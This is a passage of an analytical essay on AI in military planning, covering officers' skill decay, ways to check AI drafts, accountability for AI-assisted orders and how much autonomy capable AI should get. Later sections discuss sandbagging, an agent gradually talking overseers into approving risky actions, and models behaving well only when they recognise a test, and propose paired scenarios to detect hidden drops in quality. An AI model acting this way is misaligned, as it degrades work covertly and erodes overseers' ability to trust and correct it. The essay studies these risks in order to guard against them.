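There is little evidence that relying on AI is already weakening officers' skills and judgement. Pfaff writes that cognitive skills decay when people rely on AI and may become too difficult to regain when needed. He cites an MIT study of people writing essays with ChatGPT, but writing an essay is different from years of staff work. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that routinely handing thinking to machines may weaken judgement that officers build over a whole career, but they do not measure this either. A proper test would follow two groups of junior officers for several years, one planning with AI and one without, and then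 have both write an order without it.

One reply is that much staff drafting, such as copying unit names into an annex, teaches officers very little. The captains at Fort Polk thought their AI tools gave officers more time to think. A lieutenant could use that time to plan more crossings and have an AI critique each plan. AI could also make exercises more demanding, as it did when it played the corps headquarters for 61 students.

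These benefits depend on what units do with the time they save. A busy headquarters may give the lieutenant more products to approve. Units will also find it hard to tell in advance which chores are worthless. Taking notes while an experienced planner talks through a defence is tedious, but a transcription tool removes the note-taker's reason to work out what the planner means and perhaps ask about it afterwards.

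Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to own their problems, and advise them to stop using AI as soon as it begins to weaken their understanding of the plan or the mission. This is good advice, but officers may not notice when their understanding is weakening. An executive officer could check their understanding by asking the lieutenant who approved an annex to explain it at the map without notes.

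### Ways to check an AI's work

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI. The July 2025 game shows that making them wait is not enough. The organisers held the AI back at first, but the team still used the AI's plan as a starting point, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not mention the team having its own plan by then. A stricter rule would have each planner write down a rough solution and the scarcest resources before anyone prompts the AI. If planners have written down that they have enough bridging for two sites at the river, a plan that needs three will immediately look wrong.

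Participants in the aircraft experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and few cadets then switched to a wrong answer. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first helped.

Other ways of making people stop and think can backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people who were writing with AI and had to judge whether its output contained errors. Those who focused on assumptions judged least accurately, worse even than people given no exercise, while those who worked through "what if" questions did best. An army should therefore test its checklists before making them compulsory.

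The captains at Fort Polk recommend naming an officer to validate each type of product. This prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked, but the officer still needs the time and knowledge to do the job. The officer also needs information that did not come from the AI, such as the division's original order.

A second validator helps only if the two work separately. If each catches 30 per cent of flawed plans independently, together they catch 51 per cent. They may catch far fewer if both miss the same kinds of error, or if each relies on the other to be careful.

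Wilcox and Metcalf also want officers to "break" AI models in training, so that they see the failures before they depend on the models in an operation. RUSI's *Trust in AI* similarly argues that commanders must understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them. But watching a model fail may make officers rely on it too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Officers should therefore also see where the model succeeds on each task, and they should repeat the training when a new model arrives.

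*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people handed over more decisions to an AI when they believed it was accurate, while their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. A record of how often the brigade's AI has been right about march times would therefore probably influence officers' reliance on it more than a lecture on how language models work.

Trainers could also plant errors in AI drafts during exercises and count how many the staff finds. This would give the brigade an estimate of *c* for each type of product and could help keep bored checkers attentive. The test would not show whether staff could detect a model that deliberately conceals poor work.

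Regular planning without AI keeps officers in practice and prepares them for a jammed network. It also takes time, which a brigade with 24 hours to write an order cannot spare. The brigade could instead practice during exercises, one section at a time, with the engineers working by hand in one exercise and the logisticians in the next. If the engineers need six hours for an estimate that the AI produces in ten minutes, the executive officer will know how much time to allow if a generator fails during an operation.

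## Who answers for a plan an AI helped to write

Even a staff that checks its AI's work carefully will sometimes publish a flawed order. If soldiers die because of it, investigators will want to know who could have prevented the error, whose job that was, and whether anyone deserves punishment. The answers may point to different people, and people arguing about AI often blur these questions by using the word "responsibility" for all three.

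### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Authority is the right to make a decision and have others carry it out. Responsibility is the duty to get a task done properly. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear its consequences, such as a reprimand or the loss of a command. Legal liability is narrower, because it exists only where a court could convict someone or order them to pay damages. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that distinguishes what a commander has (authority, responsibility and accountability) from what a commander does (decide and lead).

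On a human staff, a commander and a staff officer can both be responsible for parts of the same plan. A brigade commander planning a river crossing may give the engineer authority to task the bridge company, but under US Army doctrine the commander stays responsible to the division for the crossing. The engineer is separately responsible for getting the bridging estimate right. If the engineer reports two working bridges without calling the company, when only one works, the engineer answers to the commander for the estimate and the commander answers to the division for the plan.

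People can be accountable without being criminally liable. In a case that involved no AI, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The US military's investigation blamed human error, made worse by failures of equipment and procedure. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged nobody with a crime because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Many people found this result inadequate.

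An AI agent can hold something like authority, such as permission to question the bridge company, and it can explain what it did. But it can't bear consequences, which is why Nichols would have the commander own every risk the agents create. The commander then answers for the plan, but if an agent replaces the engineer, nobody answers for the engineer's estimate. The captains at Fort Polk partly solved this problem with their named validators. The captains tie their recommendations to the Pentagon's framework for responsible AI, under which people are accountable for how they use AI, according to the Modern War Institute article.

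### Command responsibility

International criminal law can hold superiors responsible for failing to control the people under them. An early and disputed case was that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops committed mass atrocities in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known of the atrocities. A US military commission convicted him anyway in 1945, and he was hanged the next year.

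The modern rule requires more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if four things are true:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime such as murdering prisoners.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution.
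- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

There are limits to the "reasonable" measures a commander must take. In 2018, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from a distance, and said a commander need not take every conceivable measure. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court, though American military law also recognises command responsibility.

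This doctrine fits an AI poorly because it makes a superior liable for somebody else's crime. Software cannot commit a war crime, since it has no intent and no court can try it. If a commander signs an AI's plan that directs artillery at an inhabited village, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander was directly guilty of an offence. The International Criminal Court usually requires intent and knowledge, so it would probably not convict a commander who honestly believed the AI's claim that the village was empty, however careless that belief was.

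Most planning errors would not be war crimes. An error that leaves a battalion stranded without fuel does not violate the law of war, even if soldiers die as a result. Ordinary military discipline covers such cases better. Under US military law, a service member can be guilty of dereliction for negligently failing to perform a duty, and checking a plan's annex can be such a duty.

The "should have known" standard is still useful for commanders who rely on AI. Now that the captains have published their tools' errors, a commander who lets a similar tool write orders unchecked would struggle to call another such error unforeseeable. Naming a competent validator and allowing time for the work would be a reasonable measure, but checking every line personally would not.

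### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody it is fair to blame for what certain machines do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and control it. With ordinary software, a manufacturer can answer for faulty rules and a user for ignoring the instructions. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

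Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the essay on minotaurs, applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires somebody to answer for each wrongful death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

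Both wrote before language models, and neither had a brigade's planning staff in mind. Only part of their reasoning applies to it.

| Premise | Does it hold for planning software? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can fully predict what the machine will do | Yes. The same order may produce a different list of tasks on a second try. |
| The machine keeps learning while in use | Usually not. A model's weights stay fixed until somebody changes them, though an agent's stored memory can alter how it behaves. |
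| No person decides between the machine's choice and the harm | No, as long as an officer reviews and signs the order. |
| Punishing the machine achieves nothing | Yes. |

The signature makes the largest difference because it gives a person the power to refuse the plan. Sparrow's officer had no such power once the aircraft had chosen its target. But Matthias held that responsibility also requires knowledge, which a signature does not supply. If the commander cannot tell a sound plan from a flawed one, a weaker form of the responsibility gap remains.

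Hepworth and colleagues deny that a responsibility gap exists. They argue that the use of an autonomous system always follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the machine acted alone. Commanders already answer for risks whose outcomes they can't predict, such as sending an inexperienced battalion across first. Choosing to rely on an AI is a similar decision.

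But an error can come out of a chain of decisions in which no one was at fault. Suppose officials tested the software properly, the brigade trained with it, and a competent officer checked the annex and missed one error in 300 entries. Each of them can explain what they did, and some may have to change how they work, but punishing any of them would be hard to justify. This happens in human staffs too, but AI may make it more common by spreading the decisions among people who never meet, including the software company's engineers.

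### Blaming the officer who signed

An opposite worry is that an army will always find somebody to blame, but the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control.

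A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame because she could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, but an officer who signs an AI's plan may have no comparable way to notice its mistakes.

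Lack of time alone can make a fair check impossible. Suppose an AI-drafted order contains 300 names, times and locations, and comparing each with its source takes two minutes. One person would need ten hours, but five officers could do it in two, so the staff can check the order even though the commander can't. A commander who gave those officers other work should answer for that choice. If the commander never had them because the army cut the staff, whoever made the cuts should share the blame. The concern about checking time is already prominent in targeting, where critics told a hearing in Washington that AI may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

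American law may also shift blame towards the officer. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military suppliers from some lawsuits over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. How this would apply to a commercial language model, which was not built to the Army's specifications, is unclear. If neither the government nor the supplier has to answer in court, the officer who signed the plan may be the only one held to account, in a disciplinary hearing.

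Excusing signing officers altogether would be a mistake, because automation bias is already a problem and an officer who expected no blame would have even less reason to check the AI's work. A fairer approach would ask whether the officer had the time, information and training to find the error, and real freedom to refuse. If so, the officer should answer for missing it. If not, investigators should look at whoever created those conditions.

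### Meaningful human command

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues find four features in most definitions: operators with enough training and information, a way to intervene in time, a reliable and well-tested system, and a framework for accountability. They think this standard requires too much direct supervision. An enemy can jam the link an operator needs to intervene, and constant supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy.

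Their alternative is meaningful human command, which applies mission command to machines. Accountability would depend more on the whole military unit's training, controls and shared norms, and less on one person's ability to override the machine.

The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed a more specific device, the advance control directive. She took the idea from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they become unable to speak. A commander would authorise defined actions for a range of situations before the fighting begins. At the river, a directive might let the AI redirect a battalion if artillery destroys its bridge, but only along routes that an officer has already inspected. Investigators could then compare what the AI did with what the commander had approved. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine more latitude, letting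 it act on an overall intent and even divide its mission among other machines.

They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when the message arrives.

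Because the soldier survives, the story doesn't test who is responsible when a plan fails. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could say that the vehicle had exceeded its limit, while its designers could say that it had followed the commander's intent. A directive written in advance could have covered this case by stating what to do when communications fail. However, the example involves only one vehicle and one measurable limit. An order for several thousand soldiers has many more limits, and some, such as "avoid unnecessary losses", are not numerical.

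Making a unit accountable could also let individuals avoid responsibility, so somebody still has to decide which of its officers should be questioned at a hearing or dismissed. Hepworth and colleagues also regard accepting risk as a task that suits machines, because machines can quantify it, whereas the captains at Fort Polk reserve it for the commander. Calculating a 10 per cent chance of losing a bridge doesn't make a machine answerable for deciding that the crossing is worth the danger.

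### What the rules cover

The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and Hepworth and colleagues take their definition of an autonomous weapon from the revision. The directive applies to systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It would cover a drone that picks its own targets during the crossing, but not software that only recommends where the brigade should cross.

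Broader principles do cover planning software. The Pentagon adopted five in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, its personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. NATO's 2021 principles also call for clear human responsibility, along with lawfulness, explainability and the reduction of bias. Neither set specifies who on a staff should answer for an AI-drafted annex, or how much checking is enough.

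Governability is also less useful for a plan than for a weapon. It includes the ability to switch off a system that malfunctions, but switching off planning software does not recall an order that three battalions are already following. Traceability is more useful, because a record of which model wrote each paragraph and who changed it would let the staff find other errors from the same source.

Britain has gone further towards naming people. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, from design to disposal. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, who oversee how their organisations develop and use it. These officers would be obvious people to question if a planning system had been badly tested, but they do not replace the engineer or the commander, whose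 duties depend on the particular order.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues that the law places its obligations on people, so decision-support systems may inform their legal judgements but must not replace them. Users therefore need enough time and understanding to question the output. The ICRC is mainly concerned with decisions to use force and other decisions that seriously affect people's lives, which leaves out much ordinary staff work.

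The closest treaty rule for a planning staff is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. The duty falls on planners as well as the commander who approves the plan. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The article would cover the brigade's artillery targets, but not its fuel estimate or the order in which its own units cross the river.

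### What Washington and Beijing said

In Shenzhen in November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of AI. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent also described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which is a much weaker promise.

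China's account of the meeting was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

The United States and China have put related commitments in writing. After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2024, the White House said in a statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). In September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). They could use either the dialogue or the channel to work out what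 human involvement in military decisions means.

Under Bessent's wording, a commander who signs an AI's plan without reading it is "involved" in the decision. The wording would therefore allow an AI to be a tool, subordinate, partner or even superior, and it does not specify who must answer if the plan fails.

### One flawed order, four relationships

Suppose the brigade's order contains one mistake. The map shows two lines beyond the river, Amber at 500 metres and Blue at two kilometres, but the artillery annex swaps them. At hour 70, the lead company radios that it has reached Blue. The gunners check the annex, conclude that the company is only 500 metres past the river, and keep shelling the ground two kilometres out, killing four soldiers. Nobody intended to hit them, so a war crimes case is very unlikely, but the division commander orders an investigation.

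**The AI was a tool.** The fire support officer dictated the annex correctly, but an AI tool swapped the lines when putting it into the Army's format. The brigade had named the officer to validate the annex. He had the map and 40 minutes, but didn't compare the two because the last three annexes had been right. He answers for the annex and could face a charge of dereliction. The commander answers for the order, but can show that a qualified officer had time to check the annex.

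**The AI was a subordinate.** The fire support officer approved a correct annex at hour 21. An hour later, the S-3 moved Blue by 300 metres, and the agent swapped the lines when it rewrote the annex. Its instructions allowed it to publish updates without approval, so the officer never saw the new version. The officer answers for giving it that freedom, and the commander answers for approving the arrangement. If the agent had swapped lines in an earlier exercise, neither should have let it publish without approval. If it had made 500 correct updates, they would still have to explain their decision, but it may have been reasonable.

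**The AI was a partner.** The officer wrote the annex correctly, but the AI objected that it contradicted an earlier warning order. After a short discussion, he changed it. The record of that discussion shows that the warning order was out of date and that he never opened it. He made the final decision, so he answers for the change. The record also helps him, because it shows that he had a reason for the change and that the AI confidently gave him wrong information. Without the record, investigators would have to rely on his memory of who suggested what.

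**The AI was a superior.** The AI wrote the whole order, and a second agent running on the same model checked it. The fire support officer was away counting ammunition, as the AI had scheduled. The commander signed the order and answers for it to the division, but had no realistic chance of finding two swapped names among hundreds of entries, and no officer to ask. Punishing only the commander would protect everyone who set this up. Investigators should also question the general who told brigades to plan this way and the officials who accepted the software. If they had tested the software thoroughly and found no sign of the fault, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The general would still have to explain to the four families why the brigade had no officer checking the annex.

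## Does a more capable AI earn a larger role?

Researchers have studied since the 1970s how much control people should hand to machines, and most treat a machine's ability as only one consideration. A general who tells brigades to let an AI write their orders will probably defend the decision by citing the AI's improved ability, and armies do promote people partly on ability. But a lieutenant who plans brilliantly does not take over the brigade, and an AI agent could improve at every task without anyone letting it publish an order.

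### Scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version that later researchers made standard and applies it to the fifth step of the MDMP, in which the brigade's staff compares its crossing plans.

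| Level | What the computer does | When the staff compares crossing plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Officers fill in the decision matrix by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every plan with its figures |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It drops plans that need too much bridging |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the two-site plan |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the battalions a warning order once the commander agrees |
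| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto | It sends the warning order after ten minutes unless the commander stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs people | The commander learns of the order after the battalions have it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The commander has to ask what it sent |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | The commander may never find out |
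| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | The commander has no say |

The scale measures how much people delegate to the computer, not how capable it is, so an excellent system can work at level 2 and a poor one at level 7. The scale also combines several kinds of work. Up to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choice, but from level 5 it also takes over the action, which comes after the comparison in the MDMP.

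In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated these kinds of work in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, grading automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. When the brigade compares its plans, software could collect the bridging and fuel figures and calculate each plan's crossing time by itself, with an officer checking a sample. It might then only list the plans, leaving the recommendation to the S-3, and send nothing to the battalions. Automation would be high for gathering and analysing, and low for deciding and acting. The brigade at Fort Polk used AI in roughly this way.

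How much people hand over to a machine affects how quickly they respond when it fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control job. Half had software that highlighted aircraft on converging routes at the same height, and had to judge for themselves whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half had software that ordered one of the aircraft to climb. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster.

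Since both versions were equally reliable, the difference came from the job the software did. Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier pooled analysis with a similar result. More automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but made people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Students who have seconds to separate two aircraft are in a very different situation from a staff with 24 hours to plan. Still, a better AI would fail less often, but its failures would not necessarily be easier to recover from.

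### Matching roles to abilities

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), connects ability and role more directly. It rates AI systems by comparing them with people. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an exceptional one the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. Each rating can apply to a narrow task or to most mental work. The paper then estimates which ratings would make different ways of working with AI practical.

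| The AI works as a | Ability that would probably make this practical | When the staff compares crossing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Competent at a narrow task | It fills in the decision matrix |
| Consultant | Expert at a narrow task, or emerging general ability | It ranks the plans when the S-3 asks |
| Collaborator | Expert at a narrow task, or competent general ability | It and the S-3 argue over how much speed should count |
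| Expert | Expert general ability | It runs the comparison and asks officers for missing facts |
| Agent | Exceptional or superhuman general ability | It compares the plans and passes on the result by itself |

An "expert" in this scheme leads the work, so it is closer to a supervisor than to a functional expert on a staff. Morris and colleagues think greater ability "unlocks" a way of working without making it the right choice. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor may want one that can't. An executive officer might similarly have lieutenants compare plans by hand so that they learn how. Morris and colleagues also expect the last three ways of working to depend on skills such as knowing when to ask for help. An AI that ranks plans better than most majors could therefore still be unfit to run the comparison if it never asks the engineer whether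 the bridging figures are current.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from ability. They define it as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after what the user does. Suppose one agent is able to do the whole comparison:

- With the S-3 as *operator*, it calculates only what the S-3 requests.
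- With the S-3 as *collaborator*, the two divide the matrix between them, and either can take over a part.
- With the S-3 as *consultant*, it leads and asks how much each criterion should count.
- With the S-3 as *approver*, it does everything and asks only for consent to actions the S-3 has marked as important.
- With the S-3 as *observer*, it works alone, and the S-3 can read its log or switch it off.

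The agent is equally capable at all five levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on the tools it has. An agent that can only read the bridging database might run unattended with little risk, but one that can send orders to the bridge company has more agency, and the engineer may want it to ask for approval before sending each one. Even the highest level of autonomy might suit a simulation that cannot affect anything outside it. For example, a staff could let an agent wargame crossing plans overnight on a sealed server and read the results in the morning.

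None of these frameworks specifies when an AI should move from one role to the next. Nichols would give agents larger roles as they show they can do each task. The captains at Fort Polk would reserve some functions for officers no matter how capable the AI becomes. An army that fears falling behind a rival may enlarge the AI's role before it has evidence that the AI is ready.

### Promotion by evidence, task by task

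One overall measure of ability is a poor basis for giving an AI a larger role, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. The best-known measure of how much work AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that each model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Nichols, this "time horizon" has grown from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

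Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the model that Nichols describes as doing a 30-hour job but failing a ten-second one. In METR's task-by-task results, it completed the long task, in robotics, in all six attempts. It failed twice at the short one, which a model three years older could do. It was very good at writing software exploits that would take an expert a full working day, but could not solve a codebreaking problem that no other model had solved either.

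METR describes the same unevenness in GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it always got bridging estimates right and always got march tables wrong, the brigade should give it all of the estimates and none of the tables. Going by the time horizon alone, the brigade would expect it to succeed at about half of each.

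METR's tasks also differ from staff work. They are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when assessors judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Planning from a division's order with a contradictory annex is a messy task. A brigade commander would care most about the horizon for 99 per cent success. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 per cent but not for 99 per cent, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

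Testing each task separately solves the problem of unevenness, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. An AI with a true success rate of only 61 per cent on a task would still succeed six times in a row about one time in 20. After *n* successes and no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 39 per cent after six successes, about 10 per cent after 30 and about 1 per cent after 300.

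A brigade could have an AI list the tasks in 300 old orders and compare its lists with ones that officers made. It can't test courses of action this way, because it can't fight 300 river crossings. Simulations could provide enough trials, but they would only show how well the AI plans against a simulated enemy. If an AI's role depends on evidence, that role will therefore grow quickly in work that officers can test in bulk, such as extracting tasks and checking annexes, and slowly in planning courses of action. This division of labour resembles the one at Fort Polk, but it results from a lack of evidence, so better trials could change it.

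Feng and colleagues suggest a way to test how much independence an agent can handle. Testers first set a passing score, such as finding 95 per cent of the tasks in 20 old orders. The agent starts by working alone. Each time it falls short, an officer may help more in the next round, first by approving or rejecting its proposals, then by giving advice, then by sharing the work. The agent's level is the most independent one at which it passes. The result depends on who helps, since a good engineer could help a weak agent pass. It also partly measures ability, so it should set an upper limit on the agent's independence, and the commander could reasonably allow less.

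### Competence and disposition

Tests like these measure an AI's competence, but they are weaker evidence of its disposition, meaning how it tends to use that competence when the subject, the stakes or the supervision changes. Human officers can also be brilliant but untrustworthy, and armies don't promote them on examination results alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what a model's developers want. It addresses what the models can do separately from whether they are misaligned, either generally or only in certain contexts. One threat it covers is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could.

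Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. They call their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. An army choosing a model should want more than this, because reviewers who see only a developer's account cannot test the model's disposition.

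An AI's disposition could also distort how it earns a larger role. Feng and colleagues warn that people who rarely need to intervene may start approving an agent's actions without much thought. A misaligned agent could use this to gradually persuade them to approve risky actions, gaining more freedom without having planned any better.

None of these works is about military planning, and none shows that a model has sabotaged a staff's work. Still, a record of good plans may not be enough to justify giving an AI a larger role. Suppose an AI has calculated artillery timings correctly in 300 exercises over empty ground, and then has to do the same for guns firing near a village in a real operation. If the model had doubts about the mission, it could refuse, explain its concern or do worse work without saying so. The commander could deal with a refusal or a stated concern, but might not notice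 the poor work until the guns fired.

Trainers could look for hidden drops in quality by writing two versions of the same river crossing, with identical forces, distances and timings but farmland on the far bank in one and a village in the other. The plans might properly differ, but the arithmetic should be equally good in both. If the march times are less accurate in the village version across many pairs of problems, the staff has found a difference that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. But a model that recognised the test might behave well only during it. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its risk report, noting that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

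If an army's current model is safe mainly because it could not do much harm, upgrading to a more capable one removes part of that protection, even if the new model's disposition is no worse. The first claim in Anthropic's own argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that claim needs checking again after each improvement. The company also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow larger. A more capable model may therefore deserve a larger role for its competence, but the army needs new evidence about its disposition before giving it even its predecessor's role.

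### A ceiling that ability cannot raise

The captains at Fort Polk avoid much of this difficulty by fixing a limit in advance. In their Modern War Institute article, they base the limit on the argument that command responsibility is not an administrative task, rather than on a regulation. Their argument implies that no amount of administrative skill could qualify a machine for that responsibility. A sergeant may know more about river crossings than the brigade commander, and the commander would be wise to listen, but that knowledge does not give the sergeant the right to commit the brigade.

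A fixed limit on the AI's role is simple to apply. Soldiers know who commands them, and nobody has to reargue the question whenever a company releases a new model. It also prevents the role from expanding in small steps that each seem reasonable but eventually leave the commander with nothing to decide.

One objection to a fixed limit on AI's role is that people earn commissions by showing ability, and a legislature could change who or what may hold authority. Defenders of the limit can answer that an officer also accepts the possibility of punishment, which has no meaning for a machine. This answer bases the limit on accountability, so it would still apply however good AI became at planning.

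But an argument from the commission only supports keeping AI from setting the commander's intent, accepting risk or approving the plan. It doesn't justify keeping AI out of course of action development, which the captains also want, because commanders already let others draft options for them. A commander who can accept a captain's plan without giving up command should be able to do the same with an AI's plan. There may be good reasons to keep AI out of that step, such as poor plans or officers who understand them less well, but those reasons need evidence.

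### Pressure from rivals

An army may think it has no time to collect evidence. The captains point out in the Modern War Institute article that Russian and Chinese staffs also have too much to read and too little time to think, and that both countries have prioritized AI for command and control for several years. If either uses it better than the US Army does, the extra speed the captains saw at Fort Polk will no longer be an advantage. Lacey goes much further and predicts that the slower side will lose.

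A calculation shows when such pressure could justify a larger role. The numbers are invented. Suppose crossings that the staff plans succeed 70 per cent of the time. An AI supervisor finishes its plan many hours sooner, when the enemy is less prepared, so its sound plans succeed 80 per cent of the time and its flawed ones 10 per cent. If *f* is the share of its plans that are flawed, its overall chance of success is

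0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.1*f* = 0.8 − 0.7*f*.

This is better than the staff's 70 per cent as long as fewer than about 14 per cent of the AI's plans are flawed. If faster enemy planning cut the staff's chance to 60 per cent but left the AI's unchanged, the brigade would do better with the AI even if 28 per cent of the AI's plans were flawed.

Competition can therefore make it sensible to rely on a less dependable AI. But the commander can't tell which side of the limit the brigade is on without knowing *f*, and competition provides no information about *f*. Fear of a rival is a reason to test faster, but it is a poor substitute for testing, particularly when the rival's published figures, like those from the Chinese simulation, don't measure how good its system's decisions are. Two armies could each give their AI a larger role in response to the other's announcements without either having shown that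 its AI plans well.

The captains conclude that how disciplined an army is in governing AI will matter more than how fast it adopts it. They advise units to write their limits on AI into standard procedures before an operation puts them under pressure. If a staff waits until hour 70, with one bridge gone, to discuss whether the AI may publish orders, it will probably allow it.

### Moves that a staff can reverse

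An AI that earns a larger role should keep it only under the conditions in which it was tested. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and the developer must renew it if any of these changes. An engineers' agent that qualified on a training network would need a new test before it worked on a classified network, and another if someone gave it the power to send orders.

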